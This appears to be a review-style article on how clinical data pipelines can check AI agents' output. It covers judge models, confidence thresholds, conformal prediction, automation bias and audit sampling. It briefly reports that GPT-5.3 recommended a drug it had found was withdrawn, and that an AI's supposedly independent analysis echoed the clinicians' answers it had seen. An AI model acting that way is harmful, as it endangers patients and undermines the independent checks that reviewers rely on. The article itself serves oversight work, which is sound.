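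Even with a good judge, the number of errors left depends on how the pipeline uses its flags. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, caught 85% of the errors and flagged 3% of the correct runs. At those rates, if 200 of 10,000 records were wrong, it would flag 170 of the errors and 294 correct records. If a person reviewed those 464 records and decided each one correctly, 30 errors would remain. If a repair agent instead changed every flagged record, fixing the 170 errors but making the 294 correct records wrong, there would be 324 errors, up from 200.

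An agent can also check answers against sources outside the patient's chart. *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends drugs and uses one model for every role. A clinical agent picks a drug, another agent extracts its name, and an auditor searches the web for withdrawals and safety warnings. If the auditor rejects the drug, the clinical agent tries again, up to three times, or declines to answer. The test had 103 questions whose textbook answer was a drug that regulators had since withdrawn, banned or given their strongest warning. The auditor cut recommendations of these drugs by about 53%.

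This suggests that a checker can help even when it shares a model with the agent it checks, as long as it has different evidence. But a system that refused every question would have scored perfectly on safety, so the test doesn't measure how often the auditor would reject a safe drug. The comparison system also had no web search, and the study doesn't separate the value of searching from the value of auditing. Searching alone isn't always enough. In one example, GPT-5.3 found that a drug had been withdrawn and recommended it anyway.

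Choosing a checker from a different model family should help, since models from the same developer share more of their mistakes, but the gain may be small. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and still made many of the same errors. Ghafouri's six judges came from three families, and combining them raised discrimination only from 0.81 to 0.85. Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making decisions and found their errors were still correlated.

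Another safeguard is to have each agent record its opinion before it reads the others'. This should prevent an agent from adopting another agent's answer, and it preserves disagreements that can trigger a human review. It can't remove mistakes that the agents share from the start, since Kohli's nine judges worked separately and still shared mistakes. Clinicians also stop being an independent check once they defer to the model, as Amoei and Poenaru (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. Several teams in MedAgentAudit begin with separate opinions, but the study did not run the same team with and without them, so it doesn't measure the benefit.

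An auditor that takes no part in the decision has no earlier answer to defend. MedAgentAudit tested whether such an auditor could recognise failures, but not whether acting on its warnings would improve the answers. It also didn't test the value of using a different model for the auditor, because the auditor ran on Gemini 3 Flash, as did a quarter of the teams it audited.

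## Deciding which cases a person sees

Checks and judges can mark records as doubtful, but staff rarely have time to read them all, so a pipeline needs a rule for what it can accept unread. The usual approach is selective prediction, in which the pipeline gives each output a score that should rise with its chance of being right, accepts outputs that reach a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer, given the penalties for errors and refusals. El-Yaniv and Wiener described it in 2010 as a trade-off between coverage (the share of cases accepted) and the error rate among those cases.

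Suppose an agent codes 1,000 discharge summaries and gets 80 wrong. This invented table groups the summaries by score. In each row, the last two columns show the result if the pipeline accepts all the summaries in that row and the rows above it.

| Score | Summaries | Wrong | Share wrong | Coverage | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 400 | 4 | 1% | 40% | 1.0% |
| 85 to 94 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 70% | 2.3% |
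| 70 to 84 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 90% | 4.4% |
| Below 70 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 100% | 8.0% |

### Setting the threshold

A review is worth its cost when

p × h × L > k

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, h is the share of errors that reviewers correct, L is the cost of an error that gets through, and k is the cost of a review. If reviewers correct every error and a missed error costs 33 times as much as a review, a person should read any summary with more than a 3% chance of being wrong. In the table, that means every summary scoring below 95. Summaries scoring 85 to 94 are worth reviewing because 4% of them are wrong. A manager who looked only at the last column might miss this and choose a threshold of 85, because only 2.3% of all accepted summaries would then be wrong.

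The hospital may not have enough staff for the 600 reviews that the cost calculation called for. If coders can review only 200 summaries, they should take the 200 with the lowest scores, which contain about 52 of the 80 errors. The other 400 reviews would have found about 24 more. The hospital can then decide whether to pay for those reviews, use the agent for less work or accept the errors. If it simply sets the threshold to match its staffing, it accepts those errors without knowing how many there are.

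A threshold also has to work on new cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI systems that answered 750 audit questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The score was the confidence each system stated with its answer. They chose thresholds on half the questions and tested them on the other half. To pass, a threshold needed strong statistical evidence that the final answers, including those that reviewers settled, met an accuracy target. Thresholds that just met the target on the first half passed only 46% of the time. With a safety margin of five percentage points, 95% passed.

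Two systems with almost equal accuracy on their own needed quite different amounts of human review. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered 72.5% of the questions in the first half, and GPT-5.4 correctly answered 72.8%. To meet a target of 76%, Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to a person and GPT-5.4 sent 39.2%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its errors better.

However, 76% is a low target for medical records. The published figures imply that about 16% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were wrong, and about 22% of those from GPT-5.4. The researchers also tested a target of 85%, which the safety margin raised to 90% on the first half of the questions. They assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and no system's accepted answers were that accurate. Largely for these reasons, every system sent more than 90% of cases to a person.

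### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, because the agent only has to add a number to its output. Researchers often judge a signal by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. In Chatrath and colleagues' test, the AUC of stated confidence ranged from 0.563 to 0.711. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the weakest signal and used only five different confidence values. No threshold between them met the target, so every case had to go to a person.

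Other tests of stated confidence have also been discouraging. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted a complication of bleeding around the brain. Its average confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. Changing the prompt may not help much. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several ways of asking small models for their confidence in answers about medical images, and none consistently made the stated confidence more accurate.

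A language model writes in short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each. The average of these token probabilities shows how strongly the model favoured the words it wrote. But a model can give a high probability to a familiar phrase that is wrong for the patient. It can also split its probability between two names for one condition, such as "pulmonary embolism" and "blood clot in the lung", which makes it appear less certain than it is. Studies disagree about whether token probabilities are better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

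### Running the same case five times

A third signal is whether the agent reaches the same answer when it repeats a case from the start. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) compares this signal with others on 551 past emergency cases from one US hospital. A single agent questioned a simulated patient, requested test results and chose a diagnosis, so the study concerns diagnosis rather than a data pipeline. The agent ran on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that a hospital can run on its own servers.

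The agent worked through each case five times, and a small language model measured how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. This agreement score had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for token probability and 0.792 for a count of hedging words in the agent's reasoning. The table shows what happens if a hospital accepts only cases with an agreement score of at least 0.90.

| | Cases | Wrong | Accuracy |
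|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 272 (49.4%) | 3 | 98.9% |
| Sent to a person | 279 (50.6%) | 49 | 82.4% |
| All | 551 | 52 | 90.6% |

(The paper's headline accuracy of 90.04% is for a different model, Qwen-3.5. Combining that figure with the accepted cases here would wrongly give about 81% for the cases sent to a person.)

Clinicians would find an error in about one of every six cases they read, compared with one in eleven if they chose cases at random. Only three errors were found among the accepted cases, so the true error rate for accepted cases could be as high as about 3%. Some of the errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. In one case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, which matched the radiology report. The hospital had recorded diverticulitis because its coding system had no code for epiploic appendagitis.

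Increasing the number of runs from three to ten at the same threshold reduced the errors among accepted cases from seven to one, but also lowered coverage from 51.7% to 46.3%. The amount of computation rises almost in proportion to the number of runs.

Agreement also responded better than token probability when information was missing. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the history from the simulated patient, it made up symptoms. The agent's accuracy fell to 70.2% and its agreement dropped sharply, so a fixed agreement threshold would have sent more cases to clinicians. Token probability fell much less, and for pneumonia it rose even though accuracy fell. A pipeline that relied on token probability could have kept accepting cases at nearly the usual rate.

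The threshold of 0.90 may not work elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues changed the model that measured similarity, coverage at a threshold of 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9% with no gain in accuracy. They also tested Qwen-3.5 on 990 harder cases from published case reports, where the AUC of agreement was only 0.719. At a threshold of 0.85, the pipeline would have accepted 32% of these cases, about one in ten of them wrongly.

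### One run may be enough

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, got similar results from a single run. Their system, Decision2Care, chooses from lists of options and gives each option a probability instead of writing text. They tested it on 546 admissions to the same hospital, most of them from the set that Zhang and colleagues used. Its confidence had an AUC of 0.831. Agreement over five runs had an AUC of 0.830 with GPT-OSS-120B, 0.827 with GLM-5 and 0.870 with Claude Sonnet 5. One run of Decision2Care on every admission cost $1.31, while five runs of the other systems cost between $103 and $399.

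Decision2Care accepted 269 admissions (49.3%) and got four of them wrong. But 130 of the 269 were for appendicitis, all diagnosed correctly. Without the appendicitis patients, coverage falls to 35% and the error rate among accepted cases rises from 1.5% to 2.9%. A hospital with fewer easy cases should expect results closer to these.

Misleading evidence made Decision2Care's accepted diagnoses less reliable than missing evidence did. When the researchers withheld patients' histories, the share of cases it accepted fell to 35.1%, and 97.5% of the accepted diagnoses were still right. When they replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, it accepted only 4.2% of cases, but about one in six of those diagnoses was wrong. An extraction error in a data pipeline could have the same effect if it replaced an abnormal value with a plausible normal one.

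This approach suits tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as triage levels or yes-or-no labels for notes. It is harder to use for free-text answers, because nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

### Agreement means different things for different labels

Agreement between different models is another possible signal. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested it on 300 messages from a medical question website. Models gave each message one of four labels, and the study measured how often two models were right when they agreed. It tested five pairings of small or low-cost models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The last two columns show Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the pair most often right when they agreed.

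| Agreed label | Right, range over five pairs | Llama and Qwen agreed | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 90.7% to 97.9% | 72 | 66 |
| Schedule a visit | 54.0% to 63.4% | 41 | 26 |
| Urgent review within 24 to 48 hours | 23.7% to 27.0% | 59 | 14 |
| Emergency | 45.0% to 55.6% | 20 | 9 |

If a pipeline accepted every label on which Llama and Qwen agreed, it would label 192 messages (64%) without review and send the other 36% to a person, but 77 of those 192 labels would be wrong. If it accepted only agreed self-care labels, six would be wrong, but it would label only 24% of messages without review.

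Most of the wrong urgent labels were over-triage, partly because the prompt told the models to choose the more serious label when unsure. A wrong self-care label is always under-triage, because no label is less urgent. Self-care labels are the safest to accept if judged by accuracy alone, but every wrong one leaves a patient with less care than they need.

Neither Llama nor Qwen labelled any of the 26 emergencies as self-care or a routine visit, but with so few emergencies, the true rate of such mistakes could be above 10%. The reference labels are uncertain because two researchers who were not clinicians set them by revising another model's suggestions. In the Medicaid messages, Claude and Gemini agreed that most of the hazards were harmless, so a hospital would have to test agreement between models on its own messages before relying on it.

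Zhou and Li suggest that pipelines might accept self-care labels that the agents agree on, if people audit them, but that urgent and emergency labels should always go to a person. More generally, a pipeline needs a separate threshold or rule for each label.

### Voting or asking a person

When agents disagree, a pipeline can let the majority decide or send the case to a person. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these two rules in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, where agents chose lung cancer trials to include in a review. The agents read about 2,240 entries in a public trial registry, not patients' records, and labelled each "yes", "no" or "maybe". Five agents used the same model but had different roles, such as a strict regulator and a statistician, and could revise their answers over three rounds. Under both rules, a "maybe" went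 to a person.

The table gives accuracy, with the average number of human reviews in brackets.

| Model | One agent | Five agents, majority decides | Five agents, disagreements go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 96.0% (150) | 97.5% (13) | 99.2% (150) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% (0) | 97.0% (0) | 97.3% (44) |
| HopeAI Gemma4 | 96.6% (0) | 96.7% (0) | 97.3% (25) |

The accuracy figures understate DeepSeek's improvement because only 213 of the trials were eligible, so a program that rejected every trial would be about 90% accurate. DeepSeek alone found 58% of the eligible trials, while the five agents found 93% when people settled their disagreements.

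With DeepSeek, sending the trials on which the five agents disagreed to a person added 137 reviews and removed about 38 errors, or one for every four reviews. The single DeepSeek agent also sent about 150 trials to a person, but its final accuracy was lower, so disagreement among the five agents was a better guide to which trials needed review than one agent's "maybe". The five agents used more than four times as much computing as the single agent.

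With Gemini, 44 human reviews removed only about seven errors and left about 60. If the reviewer decided every case correctly, the remaining errors were all on trials where the five agents had agreed. Escalating disagreements works well only when errors cause the agents to disagree, and most of Gemini's errors did not.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Thresholds chosen by experiment come with no promise about future cases. Conformal prediction is a method that provides one, under a stated assumption. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies it to medical language models with a target of 90%. For a message-sorting agent, the basic version would work like this:

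1. Take 99 labelled messages that nobody has used to develop the agent.
2. For each message, subtract the probability that the agent gave to the right label from 1. A high result means the agent thought the right label unlikely.
3. Put the 99 results in order and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new message, do the same subtraction for every possible label and keep the labels that fall within the limit.

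The labels that remain will include the right one in at least 90% of cases. Papers on the method call this share "coverage", which is different from the share of cases that a pipeline handles without a person. A pipeline can accept a message if only one label remains and send it to a person otherwise.

But the guarantee is an average over all messages, not only the accepted ones. Suppose half of the messages keep one label and the other half keep every label. The second half always include the right label, so 20% of the single labels could be wrong without breaking the 90% guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) adds that the guarantee does not apply to each class separately. A method could therefore meet its overall target and still often leave out the right label for urgent messages.

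Other versions directly limit the error rate among accepted outputs. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) does this for facts that language models extract from documents. The models were underconfident on drug labels, which have a standard structure, and overconfident on free-text radiology reports. A threshold set on drug labels would therefore let through too many errors in radiology reports.

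All these guarantees depend on the new cases resembling the labelled ones. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) explains that the formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labelled and new cases together would make no statistical difference. A new note template, a different mix of patients or a change in how staff write can break this assumption.

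Conformal sets can fail badly on data from a new hospital. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease, which were not language models. On data like those used for calibration, the sets included the right answer 97% of the time. On another hospital's data, they included it only 22% to 25% of the time, against a target of 90%. For one model, every set in the new data contained a single answer, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. A pipeline that accepted single answers without review would have sent none of these patients to a person.

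Some methods adjust as the data change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that, on data from the Covid-19 pandemic, one of them restored the promised rate at which sets contain the correct answer, but made the sets much less informative. In a pipeline, more cases would keep several possible labels and go to a person. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This kept the rate closer to its target on general-knowledge questions, but the method needs some calibration cases that resemble the new data.

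### Confident mistakes

Comparing repeated runs can reveal a mistake only if the agent sometimes avoids it. If an agent makes a mistake in a share q of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that all five runs contain it is q⁵. That is 3% for a mistake the agent makes half the time, 77% for one it makes 95% of the time, and 100% for one it always makes. Doubling the number of runs lowers the 77% to 60% but doesn't help detect a mistake the agent always makes, such as leaving out the same 184 eyes in all six analyses.

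Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across runs stayed as common or became more common as models got larger. Four main types of error detection, including some that don't rely on agreement, had trouble finding these errors. A detector that also used a second model did better, but two models can make the same mistake.

A confidence label can miss many errors. In a separate test of Ren and colleagues' review system, three models extracted 804 results from published cancer trials. The system labelled a result "high confidence" if repeated attempts matched and the source was clear. The label was useful, since 43 of the 63 lower-confidence results were wrong, but 71 of the 741 high-confidence results were also wrong. Reviewing only the lower-confidence results would have missed 62% of the errors.

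Ren and colleagues therefore added two rules based on the source. A person also checks results taken from blurred figures or poor supplementary files, and results that differ between versions of a publication. The researchers attribute 50 of the 71 confident errors to such sources, so these checks could leave 21 confident errors. The rules help because they depend on the document rather than the agent's confidence. A clinical pipeline could use similar rules for scanned faxes or for charts that give two dates for one operation.

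A pipeline can also require evidence for each label. *Show Your Work* describes one that classifies the entry criteria of clinical trials. The agent must quote the text behind each label, and a second model checks whether the quotation supports it. Discarding unsupported labels raised accuracy but lowered coverage. The check can expose a mistake that the agent makes every time, unless the second model misreads the quotation in the same way.

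Fixed rules for known dangers can override any score, and rules based on structured data don't depend on how a patient words a message. For example, a hospital could have a nurse read every message from anyone who has had a joint replaced in the past 90 days. The knee patient's message would reach a nurse even if five runs and three models all labelled it as scheduling. The nurse would also read many harmless messages about appointments, so the hospital would have to limit such rules to patients for whom a missed message could do serious harm.

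## What human reviewers catch, and how to audit the rest

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person notices what is wrong with it, and nobody reviews the records that are accepted automatically. A hospital therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch in the cases they read, and estimate how many remain in the auto-accepted records.

### When review works

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, but they can also make it attack the skin. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could help people find these skin reactions in the notes of 160 patients. It used two GPT-4o agents. One reads passages retrieved from the notes and answers yes or no, and the other, a critic, checks the answer. A human reviewer then sees the recommendation with the supporting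 excerpts and can accept or change it.

Two trained reviewers worked this way, while two others read the notes unaided. None of the four was a dermatologist, but a specialist dermatologist set the reference labels.

| | Unaided pair | Assisted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Agreement between the two reviewers (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
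| Reported time per chart | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |

These scores imply that about 35% of the patients had a reaction. Among 100 such patients, the assisted reviewers would miss about three reactions and the unaided reviewers about seven. According to the article, assistance cut review time by about half, but a drop from 15 minutes to 10 is only a third. The reviewers estimated these times in a survey afterwards.

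Each group had only two people, so some of the difference may come from who they were. The rise in kappa is weaker evidence than the higher accuracy, because two people who see the same recommendation tend to agree even when it is wrong. The assisted pair also did better than GPT-4o had alone on notes from 100 patients (sensitivity 0.82, specificity 0.88), so they probably corrected some of its mistakes.

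Lu and colleagues also tested the pipeline without the critic, but the article gives no numbers for this test and refers readers to a supplementary figure. The comparison of reviewers can't show what the critic added, because both assisted reviewers saw output that the critic had already checked.

Stanford's hospital has used a pipeline called SCM Navigator on live cases since September 2025. It suggests which surgical patients should also be under the care of a hospitalist, a doctor who manages medical problems during a hospital stay. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary code sets the order of the pipeline's steps. The day before surgery, the code fetches the anaesthesia note and medication list, and o3-mini applies written criteria to them. The code then writes "Affirmative", "Maybe"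 or "Negative" into the chart with a reason, and a hospitalist decides whether the patient should get that care.

The pipeline had triaged 6,193 cases by February 2026. Its sensitivity was 0.94 and its specificity 0.74, measured against the hospitalists' decisions. The researchers reviewed the charts of all 19 apparent misses and attributed two to the language model. Seven occurred because the written criteria left out a relevant condition, such as active substance use. Most of the others came from incomplete notes, later complications or hospitalists' own mistakes. A better model would therefore prevent few of these misses, but patients whom the criteria overlook still go without a hospitalist.

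The sensitivity is probably too high, because hospitalists recorded a decision in only 1,077 cases and responded to about 30% of "Affirmative" and "Maybe" labels but only 13% of "Negative" ones, where the misses are. If the unanswered cases resembled the answered ones with the same label, sensitivity would be about 0.86 and specificity about 0.87. The hospitalists' decisions are also an imperfect standard, since in a test on past cases their routine decisions had found only 55% of the patients whom a careful chart review judged suitable. When a hospitalist and the pipeline overlook the same patient, the study counts that patient as a correct "Negative".

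### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

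The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14-point gap doesn't measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone, because some of it comes from the correct advice the comparison group received. The trial also concerned diagnosis, and half the advice was wrong, far more than a reviewer of clinical data should normally see. Reviewers may be less alert when errors are rare.

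*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists did a task similar to checking a suggested label. They rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% and 20% correctly.

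Omissions are a separate problem because a reviewer can look up a doubtful statement but may not think to look for missing information. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. The omissions may have mattered little, since physicians who wrote their own notes left out the same items 58% of the time. But if an agent leaves apixaban out of the knee patient's record, a reviewer who checks only the remaining entries may find them all correct and approve the record.

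Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Keeping reviewers independent

One remedy is a blind first reading, in which reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 US clinicians and a customised GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% on written diagnostic cases without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The difference between the two orders was not significant, though the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when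 they saw the AI's analysis first.

These results provide little evidence about whether a blind reading protects against bad advice. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians usually gained by following it, and the researchers planted no errors.

The trial showed that a reviewer can influence an agent. When clinicians went first, the AI could see their answers. In a sample of those cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A pipeline should therefore hide each party's answer from the other until both are final.

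Blind readings also show whether people and agents make the same mistakes. In a worked example by Amoei and Poenaru, a clinician and a model are both wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Showing that errors are independent takes many cases. At the example's error rates, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

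Having a person read every case without seeing the model's answer saves no labour, so this kind of blind reading suits a sample better than the whole workload. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people still extracted every result from a set of research papers themselves. GPT-4 then checked the extracted results, and a person settled the disagreements. The researchers chose this order to avoid automation bias but did not test whether it worked.

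Warnings can help when reviewers see the advice first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians had access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. If all three rating models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light could be green and make the reviewer more confident in a wrong answer.

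A hospital can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the records they read. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. When the planted score was only two points off, they caught 29%. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when the AI's rating was wrong, so a hospital should check whether reviewers correct errors as well as notice them.

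Escalation would correct far fewer errors if coders caught only 44% of those in the records they read. In the earlier example of 1,000 discharge summaries, the 200 that coders had time to read contained 52 of the 80 errors. Coders who caught all 52 would leave 28 errors in the full set. At 44%, they would correct about 23 and leave 57.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only how well people detect errors of the same kind. A hospital that plants wrong doses won't learn whether its reviewers notice missing drugs. The hospital also needs code that removes every planted error before the record reaches the chart.

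### Why flagged cases can't reveal the misses

In the invented inbox of 1,000 messages, nurses read the 140 that the agent flagged and found 45 urgent ones. They would have found the same 45 whether the agent had missed 5 urgent messages, for a sensitivity of 90%, or 50, for a sensitivity of 47%. The only way to tell is to read some of the 860 messages that nobody opened, chosen at random because messages that someone picks out as suspicious aren't typical.

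*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes such an audit. The paper's pipeline answers questions about heart disease guidelines, not patients' records. GPT-5.4 writes an answer, and GPT-4.1-mini checks each claim against the guidelines. In its first pass, the checker flagged 606 claims, of which 284 were errors.

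To estimate the misses, a physician read 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that a second model had disputed after rechecking 300.

| Second model's view | Share of accepted claims | Claims read | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with acceptance | 96.3% | 89 | 2 (2.25%) |
| Disputed it | 3.7% | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |

Five errors in 100 claims would suggest an error rate of 5%, but the sample contained three times its fair share of disputed claims. Weighting each group by its true size corrects this:

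0.963 × 2.25% + 0.037 × 27.3% = 3.2%

The checker accepted 14,274 claims, of which about 450 were probably wrong. It caught 284 errors, or about 39% of the estimated total. The true share could be from 23% to 75%, because the estimate of missed errors is based on only five missed errors.

Auditors make mistakes too. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a study of hospital quality reports in which manual review errors explained 4 of 10 disagreements with a language model. A second reader should therefore decide whether each apparent error is real. This won't catch errors that both the auditor and the agent overlook, so it is also worth having two people read part of the sample independently.

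### How many records to check

If a share p of the auto-accepted records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a sample with no errors:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n checks turn up no errors, the error rate is probably below about 3/n. The 3 comes from using a 95% confidence level, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The error rate is therefore probably below about 1% after 300 clean checks, but it could still be nearly 10% after 30.

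A small sample with no errors is easy to overrate. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a language model judged values to build reference labels for clinical trial protocols. Two experts then checked a random sample of 24 values that excluded the least confident ones, and confirmed them all. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% among the values the sample represents.

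The same formula gives the number of checks needed to find a problem. The last column assumes two minutes per record.

| True error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one error | Checks to expect ten errors | Time to find at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 200 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 | 10 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 2,000 | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 | 100 hours |

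Finding one error in 598 records shows that errors exist but gives little information about how common they are. Even with ten errors in 2,000 records, a rate of 0.5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.9%. Amoei and Poenaru suggest using about 1,000 cases to detect a serious harm that occurs in 1% of cases. They describe this as a minimum for detection, not enough for a precise estimate.

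The 3/n rule applies only when the sample contains no errors. One error in 300 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. These limits are valid only if the sample size was fixed in advance, so an auditor who finds an error and keeps sampling until the results look better can't use them.

An agent with a low error rate can also miss a substantial share of the cases that matter if those cases are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged messages from the invented inbox and none is urgent. An error rate of 1% is still plausible, and at that rate the agent would miss about nine urgent messages a day among the 860 it leaves unflagged. It finds 45 a day, so its sensitivity could be as low as 84%.

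### Checking risky records more often

An audit can find more errors with the same effort if it draws a larger share of its sample from a group likely to contain errors. Suppose a pipeline has auto-accepted 10,000 records, 1,000 of them from scanned faxes. This table uses invented numbers to compare two ways of choosing 600 records to check.

| | Records | Wrong | Simple random sample | Errors expected | Half from faxes | Errors expected |
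|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faxes | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 2.4 | 300 | 12.0 |
| Other records | 9,000 | 9 | 540 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 49 | 600 | 2.9 | 600 | 12.3 |

An auditor who takes half the sample from faxes finds about four times as many errors as one who samples at random, which gives developers more examples to learn from. If the auditor weights each group by its true size, the estimate of the overall error rate is as precise as one from a simple random sample about twice as large. Without the weights, the apparent error rate would be about 2%, four times the true rate.

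Oversampling tiny groups can make an audit's overall estimate less accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by stated confidence. With 200 checks spread equally over the groups, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. Checking each group in proportion to its size reduced this to 2.46 points, because most answers were in a few large groups that the equal split had undersampled. The most precise allocation accounts for variability as well as size, making the number of checks in each group proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p its error rate. Here it would have lowered the typical error only slightly further, to 2.41 points.

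An auditor who doesn't know where a system is weak can look for its weaknesses during the audit. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, tested this on a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Its output matched the human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. Their automated auditor learned to choose more examples from the categories with lower agreement.

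Their method also lets the auditor stop at any time, which ordinary statistics don't allow. It treats the audit as a series of bets that the pipeline is failing somewhere. Suppose the target is 83% accuracy and the auditor suspects that one category is at 60%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.40/0.17, or 2.35, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83, or 0.72. If every category meets the target, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an auditor whose stake reaches 20 can conclude that the pipeline has failed. Reaching 20 would take about 18 checks on average in a category with 58% accuracy. Because the auditor seeks out weak spots, a hospital would still need a random sample to estimate the average error rate.

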